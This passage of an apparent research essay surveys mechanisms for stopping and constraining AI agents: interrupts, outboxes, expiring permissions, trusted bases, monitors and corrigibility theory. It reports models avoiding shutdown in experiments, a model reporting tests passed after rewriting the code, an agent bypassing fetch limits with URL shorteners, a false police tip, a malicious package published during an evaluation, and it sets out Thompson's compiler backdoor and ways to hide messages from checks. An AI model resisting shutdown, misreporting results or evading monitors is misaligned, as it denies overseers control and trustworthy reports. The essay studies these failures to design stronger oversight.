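The employee presses "stop" after the charge but before the booking. Without `postpone`, she has paid 420 euros and has no flight. With it, the program books the flight and then stops. Her records are consistent, but she may have pressed "stop" because it was the wrong flight.

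In Haskell, an operation that might wait indefinitely can be interrupted while it waits, even inside a region that postpones interrupts. Without this rule, a thread waiting there for a lock that never became free could never be stopped. But if `Book` has to wait for the airline, the rule also means that the stop can arrive after the money has gone. Marlow later added a region that postpones interrupts even during such waits, but an unresponsive airline could then delay the stop forever. The developer has to decide which failure is worse for each operation.

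A transaction avoids the choice by delaying the outside actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent changes a temporary copy of its files, while its messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. The system then checks the whole task and either releases everything or discards it. If the employee presses "stop" before the release, there is nothing to undo.

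Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent always broke a policy. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Most of this evidence concerns policy violations rather than stop commands. The rollback tests used only five scripted runs, though they passed all 15 checks of whether work could resume afterwards.

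The outbox can't solve the payment problem by itself. `Book` needs a payment reference, which doesn't exist until the charge goes through, so the harness can't hold back both calls. The airline would have to help, for example by offering a free reservation that lapses unless someone pays.

### Undoing what has already happened

Once an action has left the outbox, the harness can only compensate for it. The usual method, called a saga, pairs each step with a compensating step that counteracts it. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares the compensating steps in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. For the travel assistant, the compensating step for `Charge` would be a refund.

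A refund is a new operation with its own permissions and ways to fail. It may not return the card fee, and some effects can't be reversed at all, such as a manager having read an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensating for an action is harder when several agents work at once. If another agent has already used a flight booking to reserve a hotel, cancelling the flight leaves a hotel reservation that may no longer be needed.

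If the stop arrives after the harness has sent the charge but before the payment provider replies, it may be unclear whether there is anything to refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an error message doesn't prove that an action had no effect. The harness can look up the result or safely retry if the provider records each request under a unique identifier, but the harness's own records can't make up for a missing provider record.

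### Permissions that expire and agents that multiply

The harness can also leave the program running and take away its access. Scoped capabilities do this automatically when a block of code ends. Cordon checks an agent's authority just before releasing each action, so withdrawing permission also stops actions already waiting in the outbox. Removing access is often better than interrupting the program, because a program without permissions can keep calculating but can't act on the result.

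But revoking access to the payment system also prevents a refund. The *Five-Plane* paper proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it later. The harness would then keep a narrow right to refund this one charge after the agent has lost the right to make new ones. There is little evidence on how well this works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none of them measured whether an agent system could undo its tools' effects after its authority had lapsed.

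Haskell's interrupt goes to a single thread, so stopping a parent agent doesn't automatically stop the sub-agents it started. The harness has to keep a record of them and stop them too. Expiring capabilities are more reliable here, since every sub-agent that received its access from the parent loses it at the same time. Neither method works on an agent that runs on another company's computers and has its own password.

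### What each criterion gets

| Criterion | What language mechanisms can guarantee | What they leave to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown and alteration | The harness can end the program and its permissions without its cooperation | Helping with the correction, for example by explaining what it left unfinished |
| Don't manipulate or deceive | The program can send messages only through permitted channels, and the harness records them | Whether a permitted message is honest |
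| Repair or report broken safety measures | The agent's program can't switch off the stop mechanism, and the harness can test it regularly | Noticing and reporting a fault that nobody thought to test for |
| Preserve correction in successors | Sub-agents inside the language inherit its limits | Whether it tries to start agents elsewhere or influence how people train the next model |

The guarantees in the middle column assume that the harness works and that the agent has no other route to the outside world. They are strongest for shutdown and weakest for honesty.

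Current policy guidance mostly calls for mechanisms that let people pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that are outside the agent's reasoning and that it can't tamper with. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, for example with a stop button. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate control system. Interrupts and expiring permissions fit these demands well, but reversal is harder to promise, as the refund shows.

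### The case for a small stop module

Earlier work had suggested that an agent unsure of what people want would obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence of their wishes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why it is risky to rely on this reasoning if the agent's program contains a mistake.

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to its user and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A sign error has a 10% chance of making the system value the −50 outcome at +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the user orders, even if she orders it to shut down. The user therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best.

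Now suppose the programmers hard-code the system to obey the command. The user orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it does anything else. In 90% of cases she gets 1, and in the rest she gets 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the command works, the user again loses on average.

Carey concludes that the stop mechanism should be a small module that people can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The module must be able to override the agent. The agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

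Language methods suit the first requirement. A stop module is short enough to prove correct, and types can close off routes around it by requiring every action to go through the harness. The requirements about incentives concern the agent's aims, which types don't change. These requirements matter less if all the routes are closed, but Soares and colleagues' warning applies to any route the designers missed.

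### Obedience is only one part of control

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts. Let *H* = 0 mean that the person asks for shutdown, let *S* = 0 mean that the agent and all its sub-agents shut down, and let *U* be the value of the outcome to the person.

- **Obedience:** if *H* is set to 0, then *S* = 0 with probability 1.
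- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a worse outcome from letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** the expected value of *U* if the agent shuts down is at least 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The expected outcome is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least 0.

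A reliable interrupt provides much of obedience, as long as it reaches every sub-agent. Carey and Everitt include caution so that an agent can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The payment problem therefore matters for control as well as convenience, because if stopping halfway costs the employee 420 euros, she has a reason to let a bad agent continue. Transactions and refunds support caution by reducing the cost of stopping, but none of the language mechanisms makes the person vigilant.

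The definition is also weaker than Soares and colleagues' criteria because it permits some manipulation if the agent does enough good to outweigh it. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

### Can a reward make an agent willing to stop?

Soares and colleagues tried to create the disposition directly by rewarding an agent for shutting down. Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 to it, shutdown earns it a reward *c*, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button. The agent can manipulate people into pressing it less or more often, but the effort reduces the value of the task to 9:

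| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* |
| Discourages them from pressing | 10% | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* |
| Provokes them into pressing | 90% | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* |

The agent does best by discouraging a button press if *c* is below 7.75, and by provoking one, perhaps through deliberate harm, if *c* is above 10.25. As manipulation gets easier, the safe range shrinks towards 10, the value of the task. A reward of 10 makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but Carey and Everitt note that the agent still has no reason to maintain a shutdown device or to avoid creating sub-agents that ignore the device.

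Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a more general limit. Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button: it shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent a press, doesn't cause one, creates only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its task. No single stream of rewards can make an agent meet all five in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its rewards, and some catastrophes earn it a positive reward.

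The proof finds a failure for each feature:

- Shutdown earns 0 forever, so the agent avoids it whenever it expects to earn more by continuing.
- Tampering fixes every later reward at *r*, which is more than twice any normal reward. If each step's reward counts *γ* times as much as the one before, with *γ* below 1, this earns *r*/(1 − *γ*), more than any honest work.
- If a large enough reward lies behind a catastrophe, the agent goes through the catastrophe to reach it.

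A harness could weaken the second point by keeping the reward out of the agent's reach, but the first would remain. The theorem also assumes that shutdown earns no reward, so it doesn't cover a carefully tuned shutdown reward like the 10 above.

Nayebi's alternative scores five things separately and gives them strictly decreasing weights, in this order: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14 points. The agent can gain at most 13 points from everything else, so it waits.

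Nayebi proves that the best strategy in the one-step version is always to wait, tell the truth and keep the switch working. Another theorem covers longer runs and sub-agents that inherit the same scores, and allows for small errors in learning those scores. But raising the top weight is enough only if *γ* is below ½, so that a reward one step later counts for less than half as much as an immediate one. Otherwise, designers also have to limit the size of the rewards, which is a serious restriction for agents that work for hours.

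An agent that always waits for approval also depends on people answering well, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest they often don't. Nayebi acknowledges that current measures of truthfulness and side effects work for short chats but need more development for agents that use tools. The proposal gives a clear order of priorities but doesn't yet show how to train a model to follow it.

### How much resistance should designers expect?

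*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown rests on unproven assumptions. An agent that gains from staying on may also care about what people want, in which case an urgent request to stop gives it evidence that continuing would be harmful. Carey's faulty agent shows how this reasoning can fail but doesn't establish how often it would.

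Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told 13 models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that telling three models exactly how to comply eliminated their resistance.

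These results suggest that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, though the experiment used 2025 models and a harmless task. They also show the value of a shutdown mechanism outside the model. The shutdown depended on the model requesting the next problem, whereas an interrupt from the harness would have worked however the model interpreted its instructions.

Thorstad also objects that training agents to accept shutdown can make them less useful. One method trains them to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple game, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer run. A stop mechanism in the harness avoids this problem because the agent can pursue its task fully until someone stops it.

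### Who decides to press the button

Even if a stop mechanism works, the agent may influence whether anyone uses it. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or steer the conversation so that the person never makes the request. An interrupt prevents only the first. Similarly, the travel assistant could tell the employee that stopping now would lose the fare, and she might leave it running.

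A mechanism for stopping an agent need not depend on the agent's motives. An interrupt works equally well on a confused agent and a hostile one, so nobody has to find out first which it is. This is an advantage while nobody can reliably inspect a model's aims. Some stops don't need a human decision either. For example, a harness can end a run when it reaches a spending limit, whatever the agent writes.

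Expiring permissions can also make access end by default. If the assistant's access to the company card expires after an hour, the employee has to renew it for the assistant to keep using the card. The assistant can still try to persuade her to do so, so the renewal request should show her the harness's record of what the assistant has spent and booked, not just the assistant's description.

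## What must be trusted before these guarantees hold?

The renewal request protects the employee only if the harness's record is accurate. Every guarantee from types, labels or contracts also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

### How a true theorem can fail to protect anyone

Suppose somebody has proved that no program the checker accepts can send the employee's passport number to anyone but the airline. Written out in full, the theorem is an implication:

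if *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*₇, then *P*.

*P* is the promise about the passport, and each *A* is an assumption about one layer of the system. If an assumption is false, the implication remains true, but nobody can conclude *P* from it.

| Layer | What the theorem assumes | How the number can get out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | It applies its rules correctly | A bug makes it accept a program that emails the number to a stranger |
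| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | A faulty optimisation swaps two variables, so the manager receives the passport number instead of the flight number |
| Run-time system | Each piece of data stays in its own part of memory | The memory manager gives an email a block that still contains the passport file |
| Libraries exempt from checking | The trusted code keeps its promises | The function that opens the passport file also copies it to a public log |
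| Tool descriptions | `bookFlight` contacts only the airline | The tool also sends every booking to an advertising company |
| Hardware | Memory keeps its contents | A flipped bit changes the label from secret to public |
| Author of the policy | The address in the rule belongs to the airline | The author entered the address of a travel agency with a similar name |

Errors like several of these have occurred in practice. Researchers testing the C compiler CompCert found no bugs in the optimisation passes that had proofs, but did find some in the part without proofs. Two similar problems affected lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean. The module that unpacks archives, which no theorem covered, allocated memory using an unchecked size from an untrusted file. The other bug was in Lean's run-time system, which could write past the end of a block of memory. Every compiled Lean program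 relies on that run-time system, including the interpreter for LLMbda.

*From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes a similar gap in firmware for small devices. The firmware's logic has a proof, but the virtual machine that runs it and the garbage collector that manages its memory do not. Hardware can fail too. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it never wrote to.

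### Shrinking the trusted base

Proving the property for the machine code a compiler produces removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux process running such code. The method also works for programs written in many languages. But as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the proof then relies on formal descriptions of the processor and Linux, which are large and need checking themselves.

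In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues prove security properties of the machine code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. People therefore have to read only one line for every 250 that the machine checks, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to get right.

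The proof checker must also be trusted, though some parts matter more than others. Lean's kernel is the small program that checks each proof. A separate component, the elaborator, translates what people write into the kernel's language. The Ethereum Foundation notes that a bug in the elaborator can't make the kernel accept a false statement, but the kernel might check a valid proof of a statement the author didn't intend.

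Language methods for agents usually have a larger trusted base than this. TACIT, for example, relies on the whole Scala compiler, including its experimental capture checking. The tool descriptions are probably the weakest part, because they are often informal claims about software that another company can change at any time.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

Most published objections to formal guarantees for AI target a more ambitious plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing three components between a powerful AI and the world. A world model predicts what each output would cause, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the output meets the specification.

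*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defends the plan against several critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Biology is harder still, because predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

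Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. Predicting only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be enough for a proof. For a virus, the model could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a type checker rejects some harmless programs. Martinez Suñe adds that the plan doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set a maximum probability of harm.

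Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the plan, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's post. If a DNA synthesis machine made only sequences on an approved list, the proof would only need to show that nobody can get around the list. This is much more plausible, but it relies on the experts who write the list to get the biology right.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, calls the plan "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. The large proofs of 2026 don't provide one, because they concern software rather than the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system during operation, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, and a monitor can detect when it stops matching.

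For types and labels, the objection about the physical world applies mainly once a tool acts on that world, as with the hotel that may not keep a confirmed room. "This program cannot send email" is a claim about software, so proving it requires no model of biology.

Critics also expect any guarantee to cover only a short period. Ammann answers with a design in which a powerful controller runs a system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would make that impossible, the cautious controller takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the powerful controller will always be safe. Type soundness, by contrast, covers runs of any length, but its assumptions can stop being true, so a company should review a tool's description whenever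 the tool changes.

Dickson's question about identity carries over more directly. How does anyone know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes? A company that compiles and runs its own agent can answer this fairly easily, but a customer who uses the agent over the internet can't. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates, which require trustworthy hardware.

### Weights and specifications

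In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a language model, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Verification tools can't handle even a small model. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, and rounding can cause errors.

Ammann largely agrees but points out that the plan never requires such a proof. Types, labels and contracts don't require one either, so the objection fails against them too. Zhou and colleagues' theorem, for instance, treats the model as an arbitrary function.

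Hatfield-Dodds's other main argument is harder to escape. It distinguishes four levels, which for the passport would be:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Property people want | The passport number stays private |
| Specification | Only the airline's address receives it |
| Implementation | The harness checks every recipient |
| Reality | An airline employee may forward it |

A proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation but leaves the other two gaps open. Some people who write machine-checked proofs professionally think the gap between the specification and the world is the more dangerous of the two. They also doubt that existing specification languages can express what matters most, such as whether a model is deceiving people.

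Ammann replies that a specification need only mark out situations to avoid, and that many people can check an explicit one for mistakes. Other approaches to AI safety have the same gap but make it harder to see. This is a good reason to write specifications, but it doesn't close the gap. The objection also applies to every contract, label and refinement type, since each enforces a rule that somebody wrote. But a rule about recipients is much easier to inspect than a definition of harm.

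A clever AI could also hide a message in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so the AI can convey at most one bit, by answering or refusing. LLMbda can limit an attacker's influence in a similar way by endorsing only values from a fixed list. But few of an agent's tasks have a single correct answer, and an effect type that allows an AI to send an email doesn't restrict what the AI can hide in it.

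Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people can avoid the dangers of agents by using AI only as a tool that writes verified software. Anyone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. This objection doesn't affect language methods, which already assume that people will build agents. The related complaint that verified software would be uncompetitive partly applies. Zhou and colleagues' policies, for example, kept their agents from completing at least a third of the tasks they otherwise completed.

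### When the program's author is trying to cheat

Proof checkers mostly had to catch honest mistakes until AI models began writing the proofs. A model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit faults in the checker instead of writing valid proofs. Some systems make this easy. ACL2 has a setting that admits arbitrary code, and a user who turns it on can make ACL2 accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. In January 2026, the public bug list for the proof assistant Agda had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a false statement, which can then be used to prove anything else. Lean allows a file to run its own code during compilation.

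A model can also prove the wrong thing without attacking the checker. When researchers asked an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, it rewrote the program correctly and then reported that the tests had passed.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is less worried, because the kernel that checks proofs is small and rejects any invalid proof a model produces. This argument is strong for the kernel but weaker for the software around it, which developers are now strengthening as well. Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against a specification that people have approved.

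Another objection is that a machine-checked proof can be too long for anyone to read. If a stranger sent a one-gigabyte file that supposedly proved a famous theorem, a successful check would be evidence but wouldn't oblige anyone to believe it, because the file might prove a different statement or exploit a bug in the checker. A proof that long is realistic, since Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

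People can know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without reading its formal proof, as long as they trust the proof checker's kernel and read the theorem's one-line statement and the definitions it uses. When the theorem is about an agent, the statement includes the agent's policy, which can run to hundreds of lines that few people have ever examined, so the length of the statement is a bigger difficulty than the length of the proof.

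The danger of cheating also applies to type checkers, and it may be worse there. The compilers for Haskell and Scala are far larger than Lean's kernel, and their developers mostly designed them for honest programmers. Haskell also has a feature that runs code during compilation, which a harness would have to switch off. Retries after a failed check help an honest model fix its mistakes, but they also give a hostile model more chances to find a flaw in the checker. A developer should therefore limit the number of attempts, save rejected programs for review, and run the compiler without access to secrets or the network.

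### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the labor required was perhaps the best practical objection to formal verification. The standard example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. A company that worked at this pace would lose to competitors that skipped the proofs.

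That objection is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes how this worked:

1. The system started with existing tests that feed random inputs to a library.
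2. It converted these tests automatically into formal specifications.
3. Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash.

Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

The new proofs take less expert labour, but they are no shorter. They come to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, whereas seL4 needed 23 lines per line of C. This comparison makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, because seL4's proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs rule out only certain kinds of failure. The new proofs also don't cover programs with several threads, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware.

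Deciding what to prove still takes human work. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had agents build proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people kept control of the models and specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their company does formal verification, so they have an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports them. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. When researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, 99.95% gave the same result. The other roughly 850, all known edge cases, behaved differently despite the valid proof.

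As proofs become easier to produce, claims that software is verified become harder to trust. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Previously, a team that spent years on a proof had a reputation to protect, and reviewers examined what it had proved. Neither safeguard works at the new volume. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties were proved instead of calling software verified.

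For agents, the best use of easily produced proofs is probably to verify the trusted base itself. A harness, a stop module or a library that handles passports is ordinary software, often short and with a fairly clear purpose. Proofs about compiled code could also cover an old booking tool that nobody wants to rewrite. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

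### Programs that rewrite themselves

All of this assumes that the trusted base stays the same, but some agents revise their own harnesses. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, showed how a program that helps to build its own successor can hide a fault:

1. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords.
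2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to every new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it.
4. The attacker deletes the changes from the source code.

The backdoor now survives every later update, although it appears in no source code. A type checker that reads source code would therefore miss it. A proof about the machine code could expose the attack, which is another reason to remove the compiler from the trusted base.

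Chlipala sees compilers as a good place to study safe self-improvement, because they already compile themselves and their correctness is easy to define. A compiler is correct if every program it produces behaves like the source program. Suppose *s* is the source code of a compiler, with a proof that it is correct, and *c*₀ is a working version of it. When *c*₀ compiles *s*, the result *c*₁ behaves as *s* describes, so *c*₁ is correct too. By induction, so is every later version. Each round may make the compiler faster, but none can change how the programs it produces behave. The CakeML compiler already compiles itself with such a proof.

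Even this theorem can leave the system too much freedom. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that may list messages in any order. It could choose an order that depends on the boss's private inbox, revealing secret information to an employee while still meeting its specification. A compiler that serves many customers has the same problem, because one customer's code could influence which of many correct programs another customer receives. Chlipala suggests that people define a set of acceptable behaviours, each fully predictable, and let the system choose one, so that its choice is the only thing they can't predict.

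The compiler proof works because every version has to do the same thing. An agent usually rewrites itself to do something better, so no theorem about unchanged behaviour can apply. A weaker method is to recheck every revision against fixed rules, as the ETAS compiler did when agents revised their harnesses. Every version then obeys the rules, provided that:

- no revision can run before it passes the check, and
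- no revision can change the rules, the checker or the program that installs new versions.

Thompson's attack shows how a system could violate the second condition unnoticed. The checker and installer therefore need to run where the agent can't write to them, and a compiler the agent has revised should never build them.

Because the checker examines each version afresh, small errors don't add up from one revision to the next, as they could if we trusted only a good first version. But a hole in the checker becomes more dangerous with more revisions, since an agent has to find it only once. The checker also can't limit changes that its rules don't cover, so after a thousand revisions an agent might have the same permissions but use them very differently.

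A developer might ask a model to judge those other changes, but that would put the model in the trusted base, which the language methods otherwise avoid. If the judge were a version of the same model, it might also approve successors that share its flaws. A model's judgement is safer as an addition to the fixed rules, as in Sapien.

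## What is lost by treating behaviour as separate, inspectable actions?

An agent can keep the same permissions and use them very differently, and a checker that inspects one action at a time may notice nothing. Types, labels, contracts and run-time monitors all make the same assumption about behaviour, which has three parts:

- A run is a sequence of separate events, such as tool calls.
- Every event that matters reaches the checker before it takes effect.
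- The checker knows enough about what an event means to apply its rule.

Odersky and colleagues require a version of this in their design, which they call "capability completeness". Capabilities must regulate every effect that matters for safety, except those the harness can contain at run time.

An incident in July 2026 does not fit this assumption well. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model sent a tip that included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description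 of the perpetrator.

To a type system, the false tip is one web request:

```
submitForm : (Form, Text) -> Page     may contact websites
```

Looking up a train time has the same type as sending the tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from using forms. A harness could have enforced most of these rules and still allowed the tip, because whether a text is destructive depends on its content and on who reads it.

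A blunter rule that let the agent only read pages would have prevented the tip. Origin labels could also have stopped it, because the model took its task from an arbitrary web page, which makes its choice of action untrusted. But either rule would also have blocked harmless search forms, unless somebody had first sorted the web's forms into harmless and serious ones. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

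### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Some rules are out of a monitor's reach even if it understands every event. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's events one at a time and stops the program when the next event would break a rule. Schneider proves that any rule such a monitor can enforce has two features:

- Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone.
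- Every run that breaks the rule has a point of no return, after which no continuation could obey it.

To put the second feature formally, let *P* be the set of permitted runs, and let *σ*ᵢ be the first *i* events of a run *σ*. If *σ* is not in *P*, then for some *i*, no continuation *τ* of *σ*ᵢ gives a run in *P*. Computer scientists call a rule with both features a safety property, which is narrower than safety in the everyday sense.

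| Rule for the travel assistant | Can the monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never email the passport number to the manager | Yes, by stopping the program before that email |
| Ask before booking | Yes, by stopping the program before an unapproved booking |
| Email the itinerary eventually | No, because the assistant could always still send it later |
| Email the itinerary within 50 steps | Yes, but only by stopping the program at step 50 |
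| Never let an email depend on the employee's visa record | No, because this requires a comparison with other runs |

Tan and colleagues use monitors of this kind for rules on the order of requests. The fourth row looks more successful than it is, because the monitor enforces the rule by ending the run and the manager still gets no itinerary.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress and insert events. Such a monitor could hold back a charge until the airline confirms the booking, much as Cordon's outbox delays messages. It could also email the itinerary itself at step 49, but the designer would have to know in advance what the missing action should be.

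### Rules that no single run can break

The rule about the visa record is an example of noninterference, and a short argument shows why no list of permitted runs can express it. Suppose a program can only send or not send one email, and the secret is whether a country has refused the employee a visa:

| Program | Visa refused | Visa not refused | Does it leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email | Email | No |
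| B | No email | No email | No |
| C | Email | No email | Yes |

The list has to permit both runs of A and both runs of B, since neither program leaks anything. Those are all four possible runs, so the list also permits both runs of C. C's leak is the difference between its two runs, so it can't be found by inspecting either run alone.

Michael Clarkson and Schneider named such rules hyperproperties in 2008. An ordinary property is a set of runs *P*, and a program whose possible runs form the set *T* has the property if *T* ⊆ *P*. A hyperproperty is a set *H* of sets of runs, and the program has it if *T* ∈ *H*.

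Many of the properties people want from an AI system have this form, so even a perfect log of one run can't show whether the system has them. For example, people want to know whether an assistant would have recommended the same hotel if the hotel paid no commission, whether an agent would have stopped if someone had asked it to, and whether a system behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching. The last of these is noninterference, with "somebody is watching" in place of the passport number.

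For ordinary code, a type checker can reject program C before it runs, because it also checks the branches that a given run doesn't take. Stricter information-flow monitors can stop the program during the run.

A language model has no branches that a type checker could inspect in this way, but the harness can still keep a fact out of the model's context. If the assistant is never told the commission and can't guess it, the commission can't affect its recommendation. Hiding whether somebody is watching is much harder, because the model may guess this from small clues in its task.

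The remaining option is to run the agent twice on inputs that differ in one fact, using handlers that simulate the bookings. Because a model's answers vary, one pair of runs is weak evidence. If the commission raised the chance that the assistant recommends a hotel from 50% to 60%, a standard test would need roughly 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That many runs is practical for an important question, but the result is an estimate for the tested cases, which is much weaker than a theorem about every run.

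### Who decides what counts as one action?

Someone has to decide what a monitor counts as an event, for example that `bookFlight` is one action and looking up a fare is another. An agent can do something important that fits none of these categories.

Tan and colleagues cite a report about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in which a sub-agent assigned to review code without changing anything also generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository. A check of the repository's files would have found nothing wrong. In another of the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude used URL shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in its fetch tool. The short and long addresses are different inputs to the tool but lead to the same place.

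The same action can also have different consequences in different environments. In a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had been told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the public internet reachable. The model published a malicious software package to a public index, where it affected outside users. The same request would have done no harm if the simulation had really been offline.

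Dividing behaviour into larger actions hides what happens inside each one, but if the actions are too small, the reviewer has to work out what thousands of harmless-looking steps do together. Better tool descriptions help, but they can't cover every side effect of software written by someone else.

### Checking results instead of actions

A more promising reply is to check an action's lasting effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an operation makes with those the application approved beforehand.

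Suppose an agent has permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The approved outcome *A* and the actual outcome *E* might be:

*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification about invoice 4711}

The agent's command referred only to the invoice. A database trigger, a rule that runs code when certain data changes, added the notification. The command was permitted and the database reported success, so the action would have passed a check.

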